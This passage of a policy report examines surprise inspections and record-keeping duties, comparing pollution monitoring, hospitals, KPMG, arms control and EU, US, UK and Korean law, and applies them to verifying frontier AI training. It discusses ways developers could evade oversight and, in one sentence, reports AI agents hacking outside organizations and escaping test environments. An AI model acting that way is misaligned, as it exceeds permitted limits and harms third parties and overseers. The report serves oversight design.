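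### Behaving better for the day

The clearest evidence that people clean up when they expect an inspection comes from American air pollution. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring stations measure particulates only one day in six, and it publishes the calendar a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite readings to estimate pollution on the other five days. Near 1,193 stations on this schedule, pollution averaged 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, a small gap about the size of the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7 percent when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and there was almost no gap when its air had recently been good.

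Several checks make it hard to explain this as a coincidence. Weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle. Satellite measurements of the same place showed that the gap closed when the EPA retired a station. Stations that measured every day showed no gap. More than 800 stations that measured hazardous pollutants with no legal limit also showed no gap, even though they mostly followed the same calendar. This fits the suspicion that Danish hospitals didn't prepare because they had nothing to lose.

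Zou also found a likely way that local governments lowered pollution on monitored days. They were about 10 percent more likely on those days to issue warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Pollution seems to have fallen on monitored days without rising on the others, so the schedule made the air slightly cleaner one day in six. It also made the air on the other days look cleaner to the EPA than it was. At stations that measured one day in three, the gap between monitored and unmonitored days was under 0.3 percent and not statistically significant. Measuring every day costs about $41,000 per station each year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six.

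More frequent measurement helps only if the instruments stay on. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Shutting off a monitor hides evidence more thoroughly than deleting its data, because the record is never made.

People can also change their behavior during a visit they didn't expect, if the visit is long enough. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has inspected them unannounced since 2006. Its surveys take about a week, and staff know when one is under way, as AcademyHealth notes. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared older patients admitted during survey weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and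 after, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Of the patients admitted in survey weeks, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, versus 7.21 percent of those admitted in the surrounding weeks.

Adjusted for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points. If the surveys caused it, about 290 fewer people died among the roughly 245,000 admitted during them. When the researchers shuffled the survey dates at random 1,000 times, the real drop was larger than 99.5 percent of the changes found with the shuffled dates. The drop was larger at major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell from 6.41 to 5.93 percent. Still, the confidence interval for the overall drop almost reaches zero. Measures that might have explained the drop, such as infections and deaths from cardiac arrest, did not change significantly, and nobody knows what the staff did differently.

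### Behaving better all year

Barnett and colleagues found that survey weeks at hospitals differ from other weeks, which is an indirect reason to doubt that surprise keeps people careful all year. If unannounced visits had made hospitals constantly ready, the weeks would look the same. Visits may be too rare to have that effect. The Joint Commission comes roughly every three years, so the chance of a survey starting in any given week is well under 1 percent. Ehlers and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that it doesn't clearly show whether hospital performance improved after the switch to unannounced visits in 2006.

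Other health systems have adopted short-notice assessments mainly because they expect them to change habits. After a trial in 2017, Australia made them compulsory for all public and private hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*. The paper is a plan for a study of whether the change improves hospitals' safety culture, so Australia adopted the policy before it had evidence on this point.

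The best sign of a lasting improvement comes from Gujarat. Besides measuring the old audit system there, Duflo and colleagues tested a new one on a random half of the plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers recheck 20 percent of their readings without warning. In the second year they also paid accurate auditors more. The auditors became about 80 percent less likely to report a violating plant as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers measured pollution about six months after the last audit, so the drop was not a cleanup for the auditor's visit. But they introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much the unannounced rechecks contributed.

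Simply adding random visits did much less. In a second experiment in India, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for some plants, choosing the extra inspections at random. In the working-paper version, they report that these plants were more than twice as likely as others to be cited for violating pollution standards. Yet the plants hardly complied any better.

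Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it visited the ones it suspected most up to ten times a year and half of all plants less than once a year. In the researchers' simulations, visits that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This qualifies the case for randomizing based on inspection games, which model an inspector deciding when to visit a single suspect. An inspector with many suspects and some idea of who is cheating can keep the dates unpredictable but shouldn't choose whom to visit at random.

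### KPMG's stolen inspection list

Large accounting firms in the United States know that their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), will inspect them every year, but they don't know in advance which audits it will examine. In the 2010s, an auditor had 45 days after issuing its report to complete the audit file (the PCAOB has since cut the limit to 14 days). The PCAOB normally waited until those 45 days had passed to tell the firm which files it wanted, so the auditor could no longer quietly improve them.

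KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had done badly in past inspections. It hired former PCAOB staff, and between 2015 and 2017 they and a contact still at the board gave it confidential lists of the audits due for inspection. In 2016 KPMG received a list while some of the audit files were still open. Its staff reviewed those audits again and revised the working papers, although the firm had already issued its opinions. The scheme ended in early 2017, after a partner who had received a tip reported it. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges over the scheme and over cheating by its staff on training exams.

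Some of the extra work may have improved those files. But the PCAOB inspects a sample to judge the rest, and the sample was no longer representative. KPMG didn't need to know the date of a visit to do this, so an inspector who keeps the date secret but not the choice of files is protecting the less valuable information.

### Short notice in arms control

Arms inspectors work under rules that states negotiated with one another, so they can rarely arrive by complete surprise. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, gives a week's notice of most routine inspections under its standard agreement. At facilities with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, it only has to give 24 hours. It may also carry out a share of its routine inspections, chosen at random, with no notice. Many states have since accepted a further agreement,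 the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors into other buildings and locations at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already on a nuclear site can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or sometimes less.

These powers were created in response to a failure that better timing could not have prevented. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the earlier system concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly built a nuclear weapon while inspectors were regularly visiting its declared sites. Baker found no known major failures of the stronger system, but there have been at most a few known attempts to cheat it.

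The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed timetable. Any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory, and three quarters of the convention's executive council would have to vote within 12 hours to stop it. The deadlines after that are counted from when the inspectors land.

| Time | What must have happened by then |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before landing | The inspected state has learned that inspectors are coming |
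| 12 hours after landing | The state has begun recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 36 hours after landing | The state has brought the inspectors to the edge of the site |
| 108 hours after landing | The state has let the inspectors inside |

A state that uses all the time allowed can therefore keep inspectors out for five days after learning of the visit. Three of those days are for negotiating the boundary of the inspection. Meanwhile, inspectors at the gates may check departing trucks, but not people on foot or in their own cars. No member state is known to have demanded a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, so only exercises have tested the timetable.

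Some of the delay makes possible managed access, the rules that let inspectors check what they need while shielding unrelated secrets. Under the convention, a state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers before inspectors enter a room. It may limit chemical tests to showing whether a banned substance or its breakdown products are present, so that an innocent factory doesn't reveal its recipes. In a building full of sensitive rooms, it may open only some of them, which the inspectors pick at random. The state still has to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hid has nothing to do with chemical weapons. The IAEA's Additional Protocol has similar rules, but they must not stop inspectors from doing the work needed for credible assurance that nothing is undeclared.

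A five-day delay is easier to tolerate for chemicals than it would be for most records, because chemical traces can last outdoors for years. In 1992, investigators collected soil from craters in Birjinni, a Kurdish village in northern Iraq that the Iraqi air force had bombed four years earlier. A British laboratory found traces of mustard gas and the breakdown products of sarin, a nerve agent, in the soil.

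### What cleaned sites still revealed

After the Gulf War, Iraq moved equipment to hide it from inspectors. In June 1991, a team asked to enter an army barracks at Abu Ghraib, where intelligence suggested that Iraq was keeping equipment for enriching uranium. Iraqi officials kept them out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. On June 28 the team went to another site near Fallujah and photographed a convoy of trucks leaving with parts of calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In early July Iraq admitted to the program. Three days had been enough to empty the barracks, but Iraq still had to put the machines somewhere, and they were too large to move without someone noticing.

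Iran had months to prepare for environmental sampling at the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran. Early in 2003, the IAEA asked to visit because it suspected that Iran had tested centrifuges there. Iran allowed limited access in March but no sampling until August, by which time it had substantially renovated one of the buildings. The swabs still picked up particles of enriched uranium that didn't match anything Iran had declared. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye. Some of the particles were highly enriched, which suggested work towards a bomb, but the IAEA later concluded that most of these had probably arrived on second-hand parts from abroad, as Iran had claimed.

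Iran destroyed much more at Lavizan-Shian, another site in Tehran, which had housed a military-linked physics research center. Between August 2003 and March 2004 it demolished the buildings and cleared away soil. It told the IAEA it had been returning the land to the city. Inspectors took samples in June 2004 and found no sign of nuclear material, but the IAEA cautioned that the demolition had made detection very difficult. Satellite photographs had shown the demolition, and inspectors looked for what had been removed from the site. In 2006 they took swabs from vacuum equipment at a university, which had links to a former head of the center, and found a few particles of highly enriched uranium.

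### Which of these findings apply to digital records?

A deleted log usually leaves no trace like the uranium dust at Kalaye. The closest equivalent is a forgotten copy, such as a checkpoint on a contractor's server, which resembles the vacuum equipment at the university. Copies are less dependable evidence than dust because they exist only if someone happened to make them, while handling uranium almost always spreads particles. Satellite images also can't show a deletion, so inspectors may never learn that they should start looking elsewhere.

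The gains from shorter notice in India may not transfer to AI either. Ranbaxy's forgeries took dozens of people and a weekend, so a visit one day early caught them unfinished. A script can change the dates on a million log entries in minutes, so reducing notice from 12 weeks to one day would do much less to prevent forgery of digital logs than of paper records. It could still help against a more careful forgery. The fake sterility records were exposed because there were no samples to match them, and a fake training log can be exposed if it doesn't match the electricity meter readings, the cloud provider's bill or what engineers wrote to each other that week. Making all of these records match could take days, and some of them are outside the developer's control.

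Predictable monitoring is as easy to evade in AI training as in air pollution, and perhaps easier. Training software regularly saves its progress, so if monitoring took place every sixth day, a developer could pause a forbidden run on those days and resume it the next morning. A 30-day run would then take about 36 days. Continuous logging would close this gap, as daily measurement did for air pollution, but only if the developer couldn't switch the logging off. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, judge that data center inspections will probably need chips that record their own activity to detect unauthorized training.

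Managed access would need the most rewriting. Logging off the computers is a reasonable precaution when inspectors are looking for nerve gas, but it would defeat the purpose of inspecting an AI developer. Watching the gates also makes little sense when a model can be sent out by cable in minutes or carried out in a pocket. The waiting time would have to change too, because a five-day negotiation at the edge of the site would be harmless only if someone outside the developer's control already held a copy of the records.

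The hospital studies are more relevant to how inspectors spend their visit than to whether they announce it. Staff who know inspectors are in the building may follow procedures unusually well for a week, but they can't change last month's logs if inspectors copy them in the first hour. The Danish result suggests that surprise would add little to a review with no consequences, such as a voluntary assessment whose findings stay private.

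KPMG is the closest match to an AI developer, because its staff were altering records and left no physical traces. The PCAOB's method of requiring files to be completed before naming the ones it will inspect would also work for training runs. A developer would have to complete the record of each run by a fixed date, and inspectors would then choose which records to open. KPMG got around this method because the list of audits to be inspected leaked before the deadline, and KPMG still held the files. If the PCAOB had chosen audits by lottery after the deadline, there would have been no list to leak before then.

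## Who may enter an AI developer's premises without notice?

Since August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and some AI systems, has had the power to enter companies' premises without notice, but only for some AI products. The power comes from *Article 75a*, a new article of the European Union's AI Act that allows inspections on site or remotely. The word "unannounced" appears only in an older law on product checks that the article refers to, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Article 14(4) of that law includes the powers to inspect without notice and to enter business premises to obtain evidence.

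### What inspectors may do inside

Once inside, officials may examine and copy books, data and other records. They may ask staff to explain facts or documents, and record the answers. They may also seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires. Copying is probably the most useful power here, because the copy survives even if the developer later alters or destroys the original. Questioning staff on the spot also helps, because they have had no time to agree on a story.

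The Commission has long had similar powers over companies suspected of price-fixing and other antitrust breaches. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* makes the same comparison. In 2006, Commission inspectors locked documents in a room at the German energy company E.ON, sealed the door overnight and found the seal broken in the morning. The Commission fined E.ON €38 million without having to prove that anyone had taken anything.

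Email and other electronic messages have been harder to secure. At the Czech energy company EPH in 2009, inspectors had the company block several managers' accounts. Someone then changed the password on one account so that its owner could get back in, and the IT department diverted messages meant for others. EPH was fined €2.5 million. In 2023 a senior employee at the fragrance company IFF deleted WhatsApp messages after learning that inspectors had arrived, and IFF was fined €15.9 million. Inspectors noticed the interference in all three cases, but the number of undetected cases is unknown.

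Sealing the door would not be enough to preserve evidence on a computing cluster. Inspectors would want to suspend scheduled deletions and prevent administrators, including those working from other countries, from erasing files. It isn't clear that a power to seal "records" allows inspectors to do this.

### If the developer refuses

When a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must help the AI Office, and call the police where appropriate. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which inserted Article 75a, also allows daily penalties until the company complies. The ceiling per day is 5 percent of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", which could mean an average day's turnover or a full year's. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, the daily ceiling would be about €1.4 million on the first reading and €500 million on the second.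 The smaller figure is much more plausible, because the same sentence of the law requires the penalties to be proportionate.

At €1.4 million a day, a company that kept inspectors out for two weeks would pay about €19 million. The AI Office can also fine a large company up to 3 percent of its turnover for defying the decision, which is €300 million in this example. But 3 percent is also the maximum fine for most of the breaches inspectors would be looking for. In the earlier example, destroying evidence cut the chance of proof from 80 to 20 percent. If the two fines are equal, destroying it lowers the company's expected fines unless the regulator discovers the destruction at least 60 percent of the time.

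### Who hears about the visit first

Before it inspects, the AI Office must inform the national authority in the country where the developer or its legal representative is based. In some countries it also needs a judge's permission, which it may request as a precaution. Each step increases the number of people who could leak the date of a surprise inspection, as seems to have happened before the FDA's visit to Ranbaxy.

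The judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why the AI Office suspects a breach and how serious it is. The judge may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can rule on whether the AI Office's decision is lawful.

The AI Office could also alert the developer by opening a formal investigation before it inspects, because it has to notify the company when it opens one. It may inspect first, and should do so whenever it fears the developer will delete evidence.

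A developer might also get warning of an inspection through Article 18 of the 2019 regulation. It gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority takes a "measure, decision or order", and the Digital Omnibus extends this right to companies under the AI Office. The AI Office can impose daily penalties for refusing an inspection only if it ordered the inspection by decision. A developer could argue that it was entitled to comment on that decision first, which would give it two weeks' notice, the same as in the opening example.

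The argument would probably fail. A hearing beforehand would defeat the purpose of an unannounced inspection, and Article 18 lets an authority act first and hear the company afterwards if the public interest makes the matter urgent. Still, no court seems to have ruled on this yet, so a cautious AI Office would record its reasons for urgency in the decision.

### Which buildings and which servers

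The power to enter covers only premises in the EU, while most leading developers are American and do much of their training in the United States. Even within the EU, it is narrower than the power in the 2019 regulation, which covers any premises that a company *uses* for its business, whereas Article 75a covers the premises *of* the company. The introduction to the Digital Omnibus forbids the AI Office to use the broader power to get around such limits. A developer that rents chips in another company's data center could therefore argue that inspectors may not enter the building to investigate it. Article 75a also has no equivalent of the antitrust rule that lets the Commission search managers' homes with a judge's permission.

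It is also uncertain whether inspectors in Dublin may copy files that staff there can open but that are stored on a server in Texas. The 2019 regulation lets authorities demand documents wherever a company keeps them, but only in writing, which gives the company time to destroy them. The inspection power covers data on any medium and does not mention location. A remote inspection might reach further, but someone at the company would presumably have to open the connection and would then know about the inspection.

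### An undeclared training run falls outside the power

The biggest gap is in what inspectors may look for. The AI Act distinguishes between a model, such as the trained network behind a chatbot, and a system, such as the chatbot itself, and Article 75a applies to the systems listed in Article 75(1). These are mainly systems whose developer, or another company in its group, also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The first group excludes several uses, including law enforcement and critical infrastructure. If an independent company builds an app on another company's model, national authorities usually supervise the app, using their own powers under the 2019 regulation.

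To enforce the duties attached to models themselves, the European Commission has to use three other articles. One of these, Article 91, lets it request documents and other information from the developer. The request must state its purpose, what information the Commission wants and the deadline for providing it. Before sending the request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which would give still more warning.

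The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of representatives of the member states, and the request for access must again set a deadline. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request remedies, such as withdrawing a model, but adds no means of gathering evidence.

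None of the three articles lets officials enter a building, question staff on the spot or seal anything. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI company staff during investigations. Of these provisions, however, only Article 75a expressly allows officials to question staff during an inspection.

| Suspected breach | Who acts | Route to the evidence | Warning the law requires |
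|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own chatbot doesn't tell users it is an AI | AI Office | Article 75a inspection | None |
| An independent company's app does the same | National authority | Inspection under the 2019 regulation | None |
| A developer trained a very large model without declaring it | Commission | Article 91 request | Time to reply |
| A developer never assessed whether its model could help people build weapons | Commission | Article 91 request, then perhaps an Article 92 evaluation | Time to reply, then time to provide access |

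For now, the stronger power, inspection without notice, applies to the less dangerous breaches. The rules for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, so an unannounced inspection today would mostly concern banned uses of AI and failures to label it. Under current law, inspectors could not arrive unannounced to look for the undeclared training run in the opening example. They could send a letter with a two-week deadline, but the monitoring data could expire before the deadline.

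Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may demand the weights of a model it is evaluating, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It may do this before opening formal proceedings. The developer can ask for more time, though the Commission must consider whether a delay would harm its investigation. This access is good for learning what a model can do but less useful for proving what happened in the past. The developer also has until the deadline to prepare what the evaluators will see, and could use that time to stage it.

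The AI Office might get around the gap by inspecting a chatbot and finding evidence about the model underneath. Article 75a limits the use of what inspectors collect to the purposes of the AI Act, which include its rules on models. But EU courts have ruled against this tactic in antitrust cases. In 2015 the Court of Justice annulled two inspections of Deutsche Bahn because, before an earlier search, the Commission had told its officials about a separate suspicion that the order for that search didn't cover. Officials may follow up on evidence they find by chance, but they may not use an inspection on one subject to look for evidence on another.

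Some conduct may fall outside the Act. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organizations. The case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

### A year of duties without powers

Developers of general-purpose models had to start obeying the AI Act on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2, 2026. In between, the AI Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law-firm blog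 WSGR Data Advisor.

A delay like this gives companies time to learn the rules and a new regulator time to hire, but short-lived evidence expires in the meantime. A developer that kept logs for 90 days had lost its log from the first day of the new duties by early November 2025, nine months before the Commission could demand it. When the Commission's powers began, a cluster that kept measurements for 15 days had none from before mid-July 2026. Documents that developers keep for years are much less affected.

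The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. It probably couldn't punish a breach that ended before August 2026, because it had no power to fine anyone until then. A developer that is still breaking a rule can't use that defense, but the Commission may have trouble proving when the breach began.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. Some concerned safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

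The heading on the letters, "Simple request for information", is confusing. For AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, although it faces a fine if it answers and misleads the AI Office. Article 91 has no such category and obliges model developers to reply.

The AI Office still describes dialogue as its first choice, so developers will often know what worries it well before it uses a formal power. Its limited staff is another reason to expect dialogue first, since searching a developer's offices and computers would occupy a sizable team for days. AP reported in July that the AI Office was adding 38 people. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, called the unit overseeing the riskiest models small and cited a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

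### Warrants and subpoenas in the United States

No federal law sets up inspections of frontier AI developers, so American officials would have to rely on general powers. The usual one is the subpoena, a written demand for documents or testimony. Courts will enforce an agency's subpoena if the agency has authority to investigate and the demand is reasonably specific and relevant. A subpoena has the same weakness as an Article 91 request, because the recipient can object before handing anything over and does the searching itself.

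A criminal search warrant lets investigators enter without advance notice. To get one, they must show a judge probable cause to believe that they will find evidence of a crime in a particular place. To obtain a copy of evidence without the developer's knowledge, they can also serve a warrant on its cloud provider and ask the court to bar the provider from disclosing the warrant. But breaking an AI safety rule is mostly a civil matter in the United States, so investigators could use a warrant only if they suspected a crime such as fraud or obstruction of justice.

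The administrative warrant lies between the two and seems the best fit for AI. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business had turned away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner, but made administrative warrants fairly easy to get. An agency can get one without suspecting the business of a violation if it shows that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. The Court added that a judge could issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspection could still be a surprise.

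Inspectors need no warrant at all in a few "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen car parts without one, and the Court upheld the search. It set three conditions for such inspections:

- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to the regulatory scheme.
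- The law must tell owners to expect inspections, and must limit their time, place and scope, so that it protects owners about as well as a warrant would.

The Court has since discouraged wider use of the exception. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down, by five votes to four, a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because a hotel that refused faced punishment before any neutral person could review the demand. The majority noted that the Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It declined to add hotels, although governments had licensed them for generations.

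Frontier AI has a shorter history of regulation than hotels, which counts against including it. The best precedent for including it is *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a mining case. The Court reasoned that requiring a long history of regulation would rule out warrantless inspections of new and dangerous industries, such as nuclear power. A court that believed AI could cause deaths on a large scale might accept the comparison to nuclear power. A legislature that wanted surprise inspections would be safer requiring administrative warrants, which allow surprise however judges classify the industry.

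*Patel* also suggests a way to protect evidence during a dispute. If police reasonably suspect that a hotel will alter its register, they may guard it until a court has heard the hotel's objection. One officer can guard a book, but protecting a training log would require a neutral outsider to hold a copy or someone to suspend the developer's ability to delete it.

As passed by their legislatures, the two best-known state laws on frontier AI include no power to inspect. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks, incident reports and civil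 penalties. In both states, officials who doubt what a developer has published would have to start with a subpoena or a lawsuit.

### Seven days' notice in Britain and South Korea

Britain's data protection regulator can search the premises of an AI developer that it suspects of misusing personal data, but it needs a judge's warrant. The judge must normally be satisfied that the regulator has demanded access in writing, waited seven days and been unreasonably refused. The judge can waive these conditions if the matter is urgent or if notice would defeat the purpose of the search.

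Applying to a court for a warrant can alert the target, as happened with a search under an earlier version of this law. On a Monday in March 2018, the regulator said she would seek a warrant to search Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy accused of misusing data on millions of Facebook users. Her officers entered its London offices that Friday night. For those four days, the company knew a search was likely and nobody was guarding its records.

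South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets officials enter an AI company's offices and examine its records when they suspect certain breaches. Korea's general law on administrative investigations requires seven days' written notice, but officials may give notice on arrival if an earlier warning could lead to the destruction of evidence. The agency decides this itself, which is faster than going to a judge but gives the company less protection. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Unlike the EU's delay, this grace period leaves the power to collect evidence in place.

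### Secrets, lawyers and security

Even developers with nothing to hide have good reason to dislike unannounced searches, because inspectors who copy records quickly will take trade secrets unrelated to the suspected breach. EU officials must keep what they learn confidential and may use it only to enforce the AI Act. In proceedings about models, the Commission's implementing regulation generally reserves unredacted files for a short list of outside lawyers and experts. For three years after the investigation, those lawyers and experts must report taking a job with the accused company or its competitors.

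Source code has extra protection. Under *Article 74* of the European Union's AI Act, authorities may see the code of a high-risk system only if they need it to assess whether the system complies, and only after tests and documents have proved insufficient. Since the AI Office may not use one power to avoid the limits on another, a developer could argue that inspectors may not copy such code on the first morning of an inspection. If that argument succeeded, it would protect developers' most valuable secrets but also give dishonest developers time to edit the code.

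Articles 75a to 75d don't mention legal privilege, but the AI Office must respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the Court of Justice has long protected lawyers' advice in antitrust searches. If a company and the inspectors disagree about a document, they can put it in a sealed envelope until someone has ruled on it. The protection is narrower than in the United States. It covers only independent lawyers qualified in Europe, and in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) the Court refused to extend it to in-house lawyers. An American judge has kept emails about OpenAI's deleted book datasets confidential. If the EU's antitrust rule applies to AI inspections, similar emails might lose their protection if inspectors found them in a European office.

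Copying a leading model's weights would create another target for thieves and foreign spies, and the copy might be less secure than the original. Outside experts who evaluate models for the Commission must maintain security protocols but can fail to follow them. Inspectors could lower the risk by examining the weights on the developer's machines and taking away only a cryptographic commitment, a short digital fingerprint that would show whether the developer later altered the weights. The fingerprint wouldn't help if the developer deleted the weights.

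The remaining worry is that officials will search companies arbitrarily, for instance to punish a critic or to look for wrongdoing they have no reason to suspect. The judge's check helps prevent this. The AI Office must also tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, and the company can challenge the decision in court. In 2023 the Court of Justice annulled antitrust searches of French supermarket groups because the Commission had not properly recorded the interviews it based its suspicions on.

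A strict requirement of prior suspicion would rule out random inspections, which the inspection games supported. The AI Act is ambiguous about whether suspicion is needed. It requires "reasonable grounds" to open an investigation but allows inspections before that point, and its inspection power comes from product safety law, under which authorities also make routine checks. Yet the judge may ask what the AI Office suspects, as in an antitrust search, and random selection would be a weak justification. American law is clearer, since *Barlow's* lets an agency obtain a warrant by showing that it chose the business under a neutral plan.

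## How do orders and duties to keep records work?

Three kinds of legal duty can preserve records until an inspector arrives. A standing retention duty requires every company of a certain type to keep certain records for a fixed time, even if nobody suspects it of wrongdoing. A duty to preserve evidence begins when a company should reasonably expect a lawsuit or an investigation, even if nobody has contacted it yet. A preservation order binds a particular company once a court or regulator issues it.

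A duty to keep records preserves less the later it begins. The undeclared training run in the opening example ended on February 20 and left measurements that lasted 15 days. Suppose the run had gone on for 30 days, and a journalist had asked the developer about it on February 10, which should have made the developer expect an investigation.

| Duty | When it starts | Days of the run still on record |
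|---|---|---|
| Standing retention duty that covers the measurements | January 21, when the run begins | 30 |
| Duty to preserve evidence | February 10, when the journalist calls | 25 |
| Preservation order | March 1, with the regulator's letter | 6 |

If the run used 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, the last six days would account for only about 2 × 10²⁴. With evidence from only those days, inspectors could show that the developer had trained something, but not that the run had crossed the threshold.

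### Ten years for documents, six months for logs

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must keep its technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. The provider must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Companies that use the system must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties don't apply until the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

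The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation that includes how much computing the training used and how long it took. If the developer is outside the EU, its representative there must keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market. The Act sets no minimum period for keeping the compute logs behind those figures, so several years later an official could still read the developer's account of the training run but might have no logs to check it against.

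California's law on frontier AI lets developers black out sensitive passages in the safety documents they publish if they keep the full text for five years. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by requiring developers to keep detailed records of their safety tests for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The governor signed it after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

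The Commission can fine a model developer up to five years after a breach ends, which can be much longer than the developer keeps its logs. Suppose a complaint is equally likely to reach the Commission on any day of those five years. A log kept for six months would still exist in 10 percent of cases, and a measurement kept for 15 days in fewer than 1 percent. If a breach continues for three years, the Commission can fine the developer up to eight years after the breach began.

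Keeping the logs for longer would close this gap better than shortening the time limit on fines. Former employees often come forward late, and their testimony, old emails or the model itself may still prove a breach after the logs have expired. If the logs were kept longer, officials could check that testimony against them.

### Expecting a lawsuit

American companies usually carry out the duty to preserve evidence through a litigation hold, an internal instruction to stop deleting relevant records. Judges decide afterwards when the duty began, so the parties can easily disagree about the date, as in the dispute over xAI's self-deleting messages.

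In May 2026, a Delaware court found that the controlling shareholder and senior officers of World Wrestling Entertainment had at least recklessly destroyed Signal messages around the time of a merger, according to A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Imposes Sanctions For Spoliation Of Signal Messages* (2026). The court held that the duty to keep messages about the deal arose before the formal hold on them, because shareholders sue over mergers so often that experienced businesspeople expect it. Lawsuits over training data are now common enough that a large AI developer would have difficulty claiming it did not expect one.

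That was less obvious in mid-2022, when OpenAI deleted its two datasets of pirated books. Phonandroid's *OpenAI aurait renommé ses fichiers de livres piratés pour effacer leurs traces* reports that the authors suing the company now argue it did so for legal reasons. Proving this would also help them show that OpenAI already had a duty to keep the datasets, since a company that deletes files for fear of a lawsuit must have expected one.

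A litigation hold can also fail because someone misreads a software setting. Staff at *The New York Times* use OpenAI's models through an internal tool called ChatExplorer. The newspaper's lawyers ordered a hold on the tool's logs, but the employee responsible believed that the system already kept them for a year. It kept them for only 90 days, and the newspaper lost about five months of logs, from November 2023 to March 2024.

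While defending itself against accusations of deleting logs, OpenAI asked to question *The New York Times* under oath for four hours about logs the newspaper had itself lost. Judge Wang refused the request in *Opinion & Order re: NYT ChatExplorer Logs* (2025). She found that how *Times* employees use ChatGPT's underlying models has no bearing on whether OpenAI infringed the newspaper's copyright. She held that the loss of irrelevant records does not trigger the federal rule on lost electronic evidence. The ruling would therefore do little to protect a developer that loses records a court considers relevant.

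### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

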